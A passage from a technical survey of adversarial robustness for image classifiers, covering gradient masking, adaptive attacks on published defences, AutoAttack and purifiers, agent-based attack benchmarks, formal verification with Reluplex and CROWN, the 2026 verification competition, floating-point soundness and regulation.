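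Gradient masking often leaves signs in the results. One is that a single-step attack does better than an attack with many steps, and another is that an attacker who can't see the network does better than one who can. Thermometer encoding showed the second sign before anyone broke it. Adversarial examples made on another network had cut its accuracy to 67 per cent, while the attack with full access had cut it only to 80 per cent. The other signs are that allowing larger changes to the input does not help the attacker, that unlimited changes still leave some answers correct, and that random sampling finds errors where the gradient attack finds none. Researchers then began to treat the absence of these five signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected that a defence can show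 none of them and still depend on masking.

### Attacks fitted to one defence

An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is fully specified, using everything known about it and limited only by agreed constraints such as the perturbation radius. Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of papers testing their defences this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They broke thirteen defences, almost all of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks. Often the inventors had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own.

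The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, with the stated aim of making the gradient useless to attackers. The original tests used attacks of 20 to 40 steps. When Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss around an image, they found plateaus separated by sudden jumps, so the gradient at any point reflected only the plateau around that point. They estimated the overall slope by averaging gradients over 20,000 random points around the image, and an attack using this estimate reduced accuracy almost to zero.

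The error-correcting defence combines several networks, each trained to answer a different yes-or-no question about the image. Its inventors had reported nearly 40 per cent accuracy at a radius of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image almost the same grey. They took the fall in accuracy as the radius grew as evidence against masking. Tramèr and colleagues concluded from the 40 per cent that the attack was failing. They traced the failure to a sequence of exponentials and logarithms in the code that should have cancelled out but made the arithmetic unstable. They removed these operations and attacked the rest of the network.

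Detectors failed because they recognised features of particular attacks rather than of adversarial examples in general. One of the thirteen defences assumed that adversarial examples react more strongly to random noise than ordinary images do, and was reported to catch 71.4 per cent of them. The assumption held for examples produced by standard attacks, which tend to lie very close to a class boundary or to receive unusually high scores. Tramèr and colleagues instead adjusted each image until its scores, with and without noise, matched those of an ordinary image from another class, and the detector caught none of the resulting images.

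None of these attacks required a new technique. The difficulty was in working out which part of a defence mattered, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

### A standard attack and a leaderboard

Much weak testing came from poor attack settings, such as too few steps or a badly chosen step length. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks with no settings to tune. It combines two versions of projected gradient descent, FAB, and Square Attack, which uses only the network's scores, so it works even when the gradient is useless. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. If one attack fools images 1 to 40 out of a hundred and another fools images 21 to 60, each alone leaves an accuracy of 60 per cent, but together they leave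 40 per cent.

The leaderboard *RobustBench* (2020) ranks defences by a common test. By 2022 it held more than 120 models. It lists two numbers for each, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022): the accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy known under any attack. It remains the most widely used benchmark of its kind, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). A common test stops researchers from choosing a weak attack to test their own defence. But the test is fixed, so a defence can withstand all four of AutoAttack's attacks without being robust.

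In 2024, a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere" passed attack tests and was then broken. It makes several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds noise, takes predictions from many layers of one network, and combines them by an unusual voting rule. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained it with the inventors' code, and it kept 61.8 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Projected gradient descent with 500 steps reduced this to 54.0 per cent. The researchers then attacked an easier version that used a plain average instead of the voting rule. The resulting images lowered the real defence's accuracy to 32.6 per cent. Averaging over the random noise lowered it to 27.5 per cent, and using more steps with a different loss function lowered it to 11.3 per cent.

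A simple check would have exposed the flaw in the original evaluation. Zhang and colleagues retrained the network's last layer so that every input was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, but the original attack found only 60 per cent of them. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) also plants failures. It gives some training images deliberately wrong labels, which the network learns, and uses these images as worst-case probes alongside ordinary attacks.

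Re-evaluations contain mistakes too. In the first version of their report, some of Zhang's group reset the allowed change at each stage of a multi-stage attack, so the final images could differ from the originals by up to ten times the permitted radius. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's inventors, found the bug, but the corrected attack still broke the defence. The attack now saves its images to disk, and a separate program checks them against the original photographs and the unmodified defence.

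### Purifiers in 2025 and 2026

Many recent defences use a generative model, a network that has learned what ordinary images look like, to clean the image or the classifier's internal representation of it. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) applied this idea in *CLIPure* to CLIP, a network that classifies a picture by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a dog". They reported a robust accuracy of 91.1 per cent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with a previous best of 71.7 per cent.

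An appendix to a later revision of the CLIPure paper traces the result to one missing setting in the code. Without it, the software did not record how each cleaning step depended on the image, so the attack received a wrong gradient. One version of CLIPure kept only 3.32 per cent accuracy under Square Attack. The other did well against Square Attack but fell to 0.1 per cent when the attack used an approximate gradient of the kind that had broken PixelDefend. The appendix still describes this second version as "exceedingly robust", which can be true only against attackers who see just the model's output scores.

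In the original results, the second version seemed more robust on photographs of cars at 4/255 than at 2/255. This is impossible, because every perturbation allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 4/255. At the time, the researchers attributed the result to randomness in the cleaning. They also reported results under AutoAttack, but according to the appendix they used only attacks with full access to the network, which left out Square Attack, a part of the standard version.

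The robust accuracy reported for a single purifier can vary widely with the attack used. For DiffPure, a purifier from 2022, *TARO* (2026) lists 81.40 per cent under one adaptive attack and 51.25 per cent under another, both on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites an estimate of about 46.84 per cent under an attack that uses the full gradient. TARO's own purifier scored 88.27 per cent against an attack that approximated the gradient with a single step, but 71.09 per cent on a sample of 128 images against a stricter attack that followed the whole cleaning process. The single-step test therefore probably overstated the purifier's robustness by many percentage points.

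Some researchers now publish the attack that most weakens their own defence. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) describes a defence for CLIP with a built-in detector. When the attack also tried to evade the detector, robust accuracy on ImageNet fell from 39.6 to 27.2 per cent. When the attack gave ten times more weight to evasion, accuracy rose to 34.7 per cent because the attack focused too much on the detector. Testing only the larger weight would have overstated robust accuracy by 7.5 points. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) re-examined AAA-sine, a defence that alters a network's scores to mislead attackers who rely on them. Its inventors had claimed that it resists adaptive attacks, but an attack that switches between lowering and raising the loss whenever it gets stuck cut accuracy from 61.7 to 41.5 per cent.

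### Agents that break defences

AI agents might be able to break defences if this mainly requires applying known methods with care. Carlini, Rando and colleagues tested this on 75 implementations of defences, 51 from the public code of research papers and 24 from a course that rewrites published defences to be easy to analyse. An agent received the code and 1,000 images, and succeeded if its changes to the images reduced the defence's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on the unchanged images.

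The researchers split the work into four steps, which shows where agents got stuck. The best agent on research code, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 defences to run in a usable form and obtained gradients for 22. A one-step attack worked on 13 defences and a multi-step attack on 11, about 21 per cent of the total. When a defence masked its gradients, so that following them led nowhere, the agent never found the right remedy. Old software was another obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of TensorFlow. The cost per defence ranged from $0.51 to $3.74, depending on the model.

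The version of *AutoAdvExBench* published a few months later (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reported that a group of agents together broke 37 per cent of the research defences and 87 per cent of the course exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30 per cent of the research defences. These are 2025 models, so the figures are probably a lower limit on what agents can do now. They already weaken the claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because an agent, unlike a fixed suite of attacks, can read a defence's code and adjust its attack. Breaking a defence on this benchmark does not always refute the original paper, because the researchers sometimes ran a simplified version of the defence or used poor settings.

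### How much a passed test proves

Suppose a tester draws 10,000 images at random from the ball around a photograph, and the network classifies all of them correctly. If the network misclassified a share p of the ball, the chance of seeing no error would be (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.03 per cent. The tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the network misclassifies less than about 0.03 per cent of the ball, as measured by that sampling method.

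Knowing that at most 0.03 per cent of the images in the ball around a photograph are misclassified is useful for random noise but almost worthless against an adversary, who needs only one such image. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 colour values, and at a radius of 2/255 each can usually take five whole-number values. The ball therefore contains about 5^3,072, or 10^2,147, different images, and 0.03 per cent of them is still more than 10^2,143.

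More random samples would not solve the problem. A single gradient step fools the linear classifier in the previous section, but the chance that a random change within the radius fools it is below one in 10^30, by a standard inequality for sums of independent values.

A failed gradient attack is better evidence than failed random sampling, because the attack searches where errors are likely. But it gives no confidence level, because the points it visits are not a random sample of the ball and the calculation above does not apply. Statistics can support the narrower claim that if AutoAttack fools 40 per cent of a large random set of test images, it will fool about 40 per cent of new images of the same kind. That estimate does not cover better attacks that nobody has tried yet. Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack is enough to refute a defence, while its inventor has to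 show that no attack can work.

Testing still has advantages. It produces counterexamples that anyone can check, and it works on almost any model. Square Attack needs only a model's scores, so it can test systems far too large or too irregular for a verifier. AutoAttack takes about as much computation as inventors of defences already used for their own tests. Testing purifiers takes more computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports that one successful attack on a diffusion purifier took two days on two high-end graphics processors.

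Tests can also cover changes that nobody knows how to define exactly, such as those that leave an image looking the same to a person, whereas a proof needs an exact description of the allowed inputs. DiffBreak, an attack on purifiers, drops the usual limit on how much each pixel can change and spreads smooth changes over the image, guided by a measure of visual similarity. *TARO* reports that DiffBreak reduced two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0 per cent accuracy in a test on 64 images. Testing several kinds of change matters because good results for one may not carry over to others. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark of nine attacks at twenty strengths against sixteen models, in which worst-case robustness across the attacks was lower than random guessing would give.

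A defender of testing can reply that strong standard attacks often give a figure close to the true robust accuracy, and that the defences that passed and were later broken are unusual designs. The record for adversarial training supports this. Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8 per cent accuracy under attack for their CIFAR-10 network in 2017, and Athalye and colleagues, who were trying to break such defences, could not get accuracy below 47 per cent. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues write that defences supported only by attack tests all ended up broken, with adversarial training the notable exception.

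Proofs can check an attack's result only in some cases. If a network is small enough, a complete verifier can determine whether the network is robust on each test image, and the difference between its robust accuracy and the attack's estimate is the share of images on which the attack missed an adversarial example. On a larger network, a sound but incomplete verifier gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. If 60 per cent of test images are still classified correctly under attack and the verifier certifies 57 per cent, the attack overestimates robust accuracy by at most three percentage points. If the verifier certifies only 10 per cent, the attack's estimate may be nearly exact or as much as 50 points too high. With a purifier that runs a large generative model many times and adds fresh noise on each run, the same image can receive different answers, so even the definition of local robustness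 needs changing.

Good agreement between attacks and verifiers on small networks is therefore weak evidence that attacks are reliable on purifiers. Most networks that verifiers can settle have simple structures and informative gradients, which also make them the easiest to attack well. Gradient masking is most likely in long, random or deliberately irregular computations, which are the hardest to verify.

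## A collision-avoidance network for aircraft: how robustness is proved

A solver can prove that a small enough network behaves correctly on every input in a region. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) did this for an early version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system advises an aircraft whether and how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, is nearby.

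The collision-avoidance system originally stored its advice in a table that covered the possible encounters. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so the developers trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes. The previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values) determine which network runs. Each network takes five inputs, which are the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It then scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score, whereas image classifiers usually select the class with the highest.

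Earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues objected that simulations cannot rule out a wrong answer between the simulated points.

### Ten rules and five points

The researchers wrote ten rules of the form "if the inputs lie in these ranges, the scores must satisfy this condition". One rule concerns an intruder almost straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and flying towards the aircraft, with both at high speed. For all inputs in those ranges, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The table lists seven of the ten rules.

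| Situation and required output | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved for 41, timeout for 4 | 110 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 |
| Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 |
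| Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timeout | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated | 11 |

The 35 networks violated one rule because they strongly favour repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The researchers report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable, so the rule was stricter than the developers needed. For the other violated rule, the solver found an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had also shown this disagreement, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

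These rules cover large regions with a physical meaning, and an expert can give the right advice for each region. This avoids the problem with balls around images, where nobody checks that the true class stays the same throughout the ball. But the proofs concern only the network's scores. They don't show that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision, which depends on how both aircraft move. Katz and colleagues left that question for later work.

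The researchers also tested local robustness at five inputs to one network, with L-infinity radii from 0.01 to 0.1. At three inputs, the network was robust at every radius tested. At the other two, the solver proved robustness at 0.025 and found an adversarial example at 0.05. Proofs took much longer at larger radii. At one input, the time rose from 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 to about four hours at 0.1. They also tried to prove global robustness, meaning that any two inputs within a given distance of each other, anywhere in the input space, receive similar scores. This proof requires two copies of the network side by side, and it worked only on small networks.

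### One small network and three ways to bound it

The hidden layers of these networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of the previous layer's values and outputs ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The unit is active in the first case and inactive in the second. If the state of every unit is known, the network reduces to one weighted sum, whose worst value over a box is easy to calculate, as it was for the linear classifier. The difficulty comes from units that are active for some inputs in the box and inactive for others.

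Take a network with one input and two ReLUs:

y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1.

Let y be the score of the correct class minus the score of the only other class. The two ReLU terms add up to the absolute value of x, so y is smallest at x = −1 and x = 1, where it equals 0.5. Since this minimum is positive, the network is robust on this interval. A verifier has to prove a positive lower bound on y without this shortcut.

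Interval bound propagation calculates a lower and an upper bound for each value in the network, working from input to output. Since x lies in [−1, 1], ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both lie in [0, 1]. The lower bound on y is then 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which is too low to prove robustness. The bound is loose because intervals don't track which inputs produce each value, so the calculation allows both ReLUs to equal 1 at the same time, although one requires x = 1 and the other x = −1. The method is fast, needing only about as much computation as running the network twice. It also extends to other sums and products, including those in the arithmetic circuit of a neurosymbolic system.

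Splitting the input range at zero removes the error. If x is between 0 and 1, the second ReLU is inactive and y = 1.5 − x, which is at least 0.5. If x is between −1 and 0, the first ReLU is inactive and y = 1.5 + x, which is also at least 0.5. The two cases cover the whole interval, so they prove robustness.

A third method replaces each ReLU with a straight line that is never below it. On [−1, 1], the line (x + 1)/2 rises from 0 to 1 and lies on or above ReLU(x). Its mirror image (1 − x)/2 lies on or above ReLU(−x). Therefore

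y ≥ 1.5 − (x + 1)/2 − (1 − x)/2 = 0.5.

This gives the exact answer without splitting, because the bounds still depend on x, so the two occurrences of x cancel. In general, if a unit's weighted sum z ranges from l (negative) to u (positive), the line u(z − l)/(u − l) is a valid upper bound on the unit's output, and any line a × z with a slope a between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound.

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced this method under the name CROWN. CROWN chooses lines to suit each unit and also handles activation functions other than ReLU. Starting from the output, it replaces each layer with its linear bounds until only the input values remain, then calculates the worst case over the ball.

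The choice of slope can decide whether a proof succeeds. A second small network, y = ReLU(x) − x/2 + 0.2, has a true minimum of 0.2 on the same interval, at x = 0. With a slope of 0 for the lower line, the bound is the minimum of −x/2 + 0.2, which is −0.3. A slope of 1 also gives −0.3, but a slope of 1/2 makes x cancel and gives exactly 0.2. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor choice may waste time but cannot produce a false proof. A later version, α-CROWN, improves the slopes by gradient ascent.

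Linear bounds aren't always this tight. At x = 0 the upper line is at 0.5, while the ReLU outputs 0. This gap didn't loosen the final bounds in the first example because the worst cases were at the ends of the interval, where the line and the ReLU meet. In a deep network, the gaps in one layer widen the ranges computed for the next, which loosens that layer's lines too.

### How Reluplex searches

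Reluplex searches for a counterexample, and showing that none exists proves the property. For the first small network, a counterexample is an x in [−1, 1] that makes y zero or negative. Reluplex introduces separate variables p and q for the outputs of the two ReLUs and at first ignores how they depend on x. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities, can then find values such as x = 0, p = 1.5 and q = 0, which make y zero. But p should be ReLU(0) = 0, so Reluplex tries to repair the mismatch. This may break another condition, which it then has to repair.

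When the same unit keeps needing repair, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one for each state of the unit. The researchers set the threshold at five repairs. If x is at least 0, p equals x and q is 0, so y can reach zero only if x is at least 1.5, which is outside the interval. If x is at most 0, y can reach zero only if x is −1.5 or less, which is also impossible, so no counterexample exists. The method is complete because n units have at most 2^n combinations of states, and simplex can settle each one.

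An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so there are 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations of unit states, far too many to enumerate. Reluplex avoided checking most of them by tightening the range of each variable during the search. After splitting on about 10 per cent of the units, it could often use these ranges to fix the states of all the others. Checking the first rule in the table took about 1.5 million splits over 41 networks, with an average maximum depth of 47 nested splits.

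Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, with a limit of four hours per query. Two solvers answered none, two answered two each and one answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any query. The ACAS Xu networks were about ten times larger than any previously verified.

### Why no fast method works for every network

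Katz and colleagues argued that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a polynomial in the size of the problem. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be translated into it. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

The argument translates 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all clauses at once. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. "Not c" becomes 1 − c, and the whole clause becomes

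1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c))).

If at least one of the three terms is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the clause equals 1. If all three are 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and the clause equals 0. A final unit adds the values of all n clauses. The formula has a solution exactly when some input of zeros and ones makes this sum equal n, so a verifier that was fast for all networks could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

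Network inputs can take values between 0 and 1, however, so the translation must exclude values such as 0.5. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found a flaw in this part of the original proof. Katz and colleagues had added units that compute ReLU(s − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + s), where s is a small number, and required the result to lie between 0 and s. At x = 0.5 both terms are 0, so the condition allows 0.5. Requiring the result to equal s would leave only x = 0 and x = 1.

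Sälzer and Lange also repaired the argument that the problem is in NP. The original proof used an input as the proposed solution but did not show that a suitable input can be written with a reasonable number of digits. Their repair uses the state of each ReLU instead. Once the states are fixed, the rest is a system of linear inequalities, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. The difficulty is therefore in choosing the states, which Reluplex does by splitting into cases.

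The corrected result holds even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, so using a shallow network does not avoid the problem. But it is a worst-case result and does not imply that a particular trained network is hard to verify. If every case were as hard as the worst, verifying the ACAS Xu networks would have been infeasible.

### Bounding first and splitting when necessary

Most leading verifiers now combine bounds with splitting, which is called branch and bound. The verifier first computes a lower bound on the lead over the whole region, usually with linear bounds. If the bound is positive, the proof is done. Otherwise, the verifier splits the region in two, either where one ReLU changes state or in the middle of one input's range, and bounds each part separately. It discards the parts it has proved and keeps splitting the others until it has proved them all, finds a counterexample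 or runs out of time. In the first small network, intervals fail over the whole range, but after one split at x = 0 they give 0.5 on each side.

The tool α,β-CROWN processes many parts at once on a graphics processor. It also includes each split's conditions in its linear bounds, so a bound for the case where a unit is active need not account for inputs that make it inactive. Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits but take longer to compute, and much of a verifier's design involves balancing these effects.

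*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) obtains tighter bounds by giving up certainty. The method estimates each unit's range by running the network on random points from the ball, then uses these narrower ranges to draw the lines. With at least 99 per cent confidence, it certified radii up to 3.6 times larger than worst-case methods did. It also answered some contest problems that exact tools had left unsolved.

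Marzari and colleagues argue that ordinary verification is too strict for some purposes because it treats a single bad point the same as a large unsafe area. Their argument is reasonable for random disturbances but not for an adversary, so their result is not a certificate in the sense used here.

### The 2026 competition

The annual competition in neural network verification shows the progress of these methods. Ladner and colleagues report on thirteen tools that competed in 2026. The main track had 24 sets of problems with 3,373 queries in all, and each set counted equally towards the final score.

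α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points, and it settled 94 per cent of the queries, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points, followed by PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had built Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It gave no wrong answers in the main track.

Three tools have now settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query, including those on which Reluplex had run out of time. The winning tool often needed only about two seconds. These tools ran on graphics processors, so the improvement over Reluplex reflects faster hardware as well as better algorithms.

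| Networks | Parameters | Queries | Proofs by α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic signs, binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Tiny ImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| VGG16, ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

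The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its queries allow a change to only one pixel. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, with two or three layers, yet the winning tool could not settle 77 of their 200 queries at a radius of 1/255. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks. The percentages do not apply to randomly chosen images, because the organisers of several sets removed the queries that a simple verifier could settle immediately.

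### How anyone knows that a verifier is right

The penalty for a wrong answer equals the points for fifteen correct ones, and in 2026 this changed the ranking of several tools. NeuralSAT answered 963 of 1,080 queries about sentence classifiers correctly but got 86 wrong, so its total was negative and it scored zero for the set. α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer in the main track, without which it would have placed first on that set of problems. Agate had 955 wrong results, partly because of a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

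The organisers can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample or the answer is known beforehand. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer queries, and the next best tool reported 123. Nobody refuted ACT's proofs, but the designers of that set had removed almost all the queries with known adversarial examples, and they warn that the set may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT was also penalised for seven wrong results on a different set, so its perfect score on the transformers is weak evidence that its proofs there are correct.

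Two other sets address this problem directly. One uses the translation of 3-SAT described above, with 50 formulas that have a solution and 50 that do not, so the organisers know every answer. A deliberately simple tool called SuperSimple got 14 of these wrong. The other set, SoundnessBench, contains networks with planted counterexamples that projected gradient descent is unlikely to find. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 of the 60 queries in this set. SuperSimple, which relies on projected gradient descent for its search, found none.

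The stricter counterexample check introduced in 2026 also protects tools with correct proofs from being wrongly refuted. The organisers now run every submitted input through one fixed version of a standard program and ignore the outputs the tool reported. In the longer term, they want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check, so that nobody has to trust the verifier's code.

### Proofs about real numbers, programs that round

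A correct proof can fail to apply to the program that runs on the aircraft, because computers round their results. *No Soundness in the Real World* gives the example of 2^24 + 1 − 2^24. The exact result is 1, and double-precision arithmetic also gives 1. Single precision stores fewer digits, so it rounds 2^24 + 1 down to 2^24 and returns 0.

Suppose a network computes the lead of the correct class as (2^24 + x) − 2^24 − 0.5, and x is 1. A proof over the real numbers would correctly give a lead of 0.5, but the deployed program, running in single precision, gets −0.5 and chooses the wrong class. Adding the same numbers in a different order could give the right answer, so a proof about the deployed program must also account for the order of operations.

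Real networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, but attackers can still exploit rounding errors. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) constructed adversarial images for networks that a verifier had certified as robust. Those images were not small changes to ordinary test images, so the problem might have arisen only in artificial cases. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) ruled this out by finding adversarial examples inside the certified radius of unaltered test images.

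The verifier's arithmetic can also introduce errors. Reluplex used double-precision arithmetic because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations from the original ones if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that these checks increase confidence but do not guarantee soundness, so the ACAS Xu results are not proofs in the strictest sense.

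A verifier can avoid the problem by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and by allowing for rounding in the deployed network. If it proves a lead of 0.3 and shows that rounding can change the lead by at most 0.001, rounding cannot change the answer. PyRAT can compute bounds that are sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) studies the same problem for another kind of certificate, on fairly small networks such as an MNIST classifier with eight layers of 128 units. The network can also be run in integer arithmetic, which a verifier can model exactly.

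### Training networks that are easier to certify

Verifiers work much better on networks trained to be easy to verify. Certified training uses an upper bound on the largest loss in the ball, whereas adversarial training can underestimate that loss. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* uses CROWN-IBP, a form of certified training in which a verifier computes lower bounds on the correct class's lead over each rival, and the usual training loss is applied to these bounds instead of the actual leads. The loss therefore falls both when the network becomes more robust and when the bounds become tighter.

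Bounds are very loose early in training, and a network that has to satisfy them everywhere loses much of its accuracy. Newer methods therefore combine the pessimistic bound with an attack. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also train the network to imitate an adversarially trained one, which raises certified accuracy but adds computation.

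The 2026 competition included networks from MTL-IBP, a method that combines an attack with interval bounds. The organisers had tested them on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image.

| Radius (L-infinity) | Network | Accuracy on unchanged images | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
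| 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Ladner and colleagues describe these networks as state of the art, but 35.5 per cent is not the highest known result at the larger radius, 8/255, though it is good for ordinary ReLU networks. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* reports that the best results at this radius come from networks with a limited Lipschitz constant, which is the most a score can change per unit change in the input. If no score can change by more than the L-infinity size of the perturbation, a lead of 0.1 for the correct score certifies any radius below 0.05, because the correct score can fall, and a rival's can rise, by less than 0.05. The certificate takes one run of the network and no search.

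At 2/255 the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but it may be more robust, because the verifier timed out on some images. The wide network's true robust accuracy lies between 60.3 and 74.6 per cent, depending on how many of those images are robust, while the standard network's lies between 66.0 and 72.6 per cent. At 8/255 the verifier timed out on almost no images, so the figures are limited by the networks' own robustness, and a better verifier would barely raise them.

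Networks certified at 8/255 are also far less accurate than networks that are only tested against attacks. A conventionally trained network classifies about 95 per cent of unchanged CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 57 per cent for the certified network. Adversarially trained networks have kept more than 60 per cent accuracy under attack at the same radius, which is higher than the certified network's accuracy on unchanged images. However, a better attack cannot lower the certified figure, barring rounding and errors in the verifier. Whether this assurance justifies the lost accuracy depends on the use, but four errors in ten would usually rule the network out of a system that must classify ordinary images correctly.

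The proofs also require a lot of computation. For images of at most 64 by 64 pixels, Kaulen and colleagues computed most of their certified accuracies on a cluster whose machines each had four H100 graphics processors.

### What regulators and standards ask for

Developers of aircraft equipment are likely users of such proofs because they have to satisfy a certification authority. The manufacturer Collins Aerospace supplied the competition with networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last. The rules for these networks require, for example, that the estimate stay stable when sensor readings change by 5 to 40 per cent, and that it fall in an expected range under given conditions. Seven tools settled all 62 queries. Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also published a joint report on formal methods for machine learning in 2023. In its 2024 concept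 paper on machine learning, EASA asks applicants to verify that a trained model is stable and remains robust in adverse conditions. The paper is guidance and does not require a formal proof.

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to select, apply and manage formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. It sets no radius or certified accuracy that a network must reach, leaving those choices to the developer, the customer or the regulator.

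Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against inputs designed to make a model err, and the article explicitly mentions adversarial examples. It does not specify a norm, a radius or a method of proof, so a developer could in principle rely on testing. The article does not apply directly to aircraft equipment covered by EU aviation law, but under the Act, the authorities that write the aviation rules must take its requirements into account.

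## Digits that must sum to five: when a rule spreads an error and when it contains one

A verifier for a single network can bound how far the network's outputs move when its input varies within a ball. In a neurosymbolic system, those outputs then pass through rules, which can affect how an error spreads. Teso (2020), in *Does Symbolic Knowledge Prevent Adversarial Fooling?*, gives an example in which a correct rule carries an error from one digit to another. Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, prove that in their kind of system the reasoning step never enlarges a change. Both results hold because the two systems use their rules differently.

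### One attacked image, two wrong digits

In Teso's example, a network reads two MNIST images of digits from 1 to 4, and a rule requires the digits to sum to 5. The first image shows a 1, and the network gives 1 a probability of 0.9 and 2 a probability of 0.1. The second image shows a 4 but is almost unreadable, so the network gives 4 a probability of 0.251 and each of the other three digits about 0.2497.

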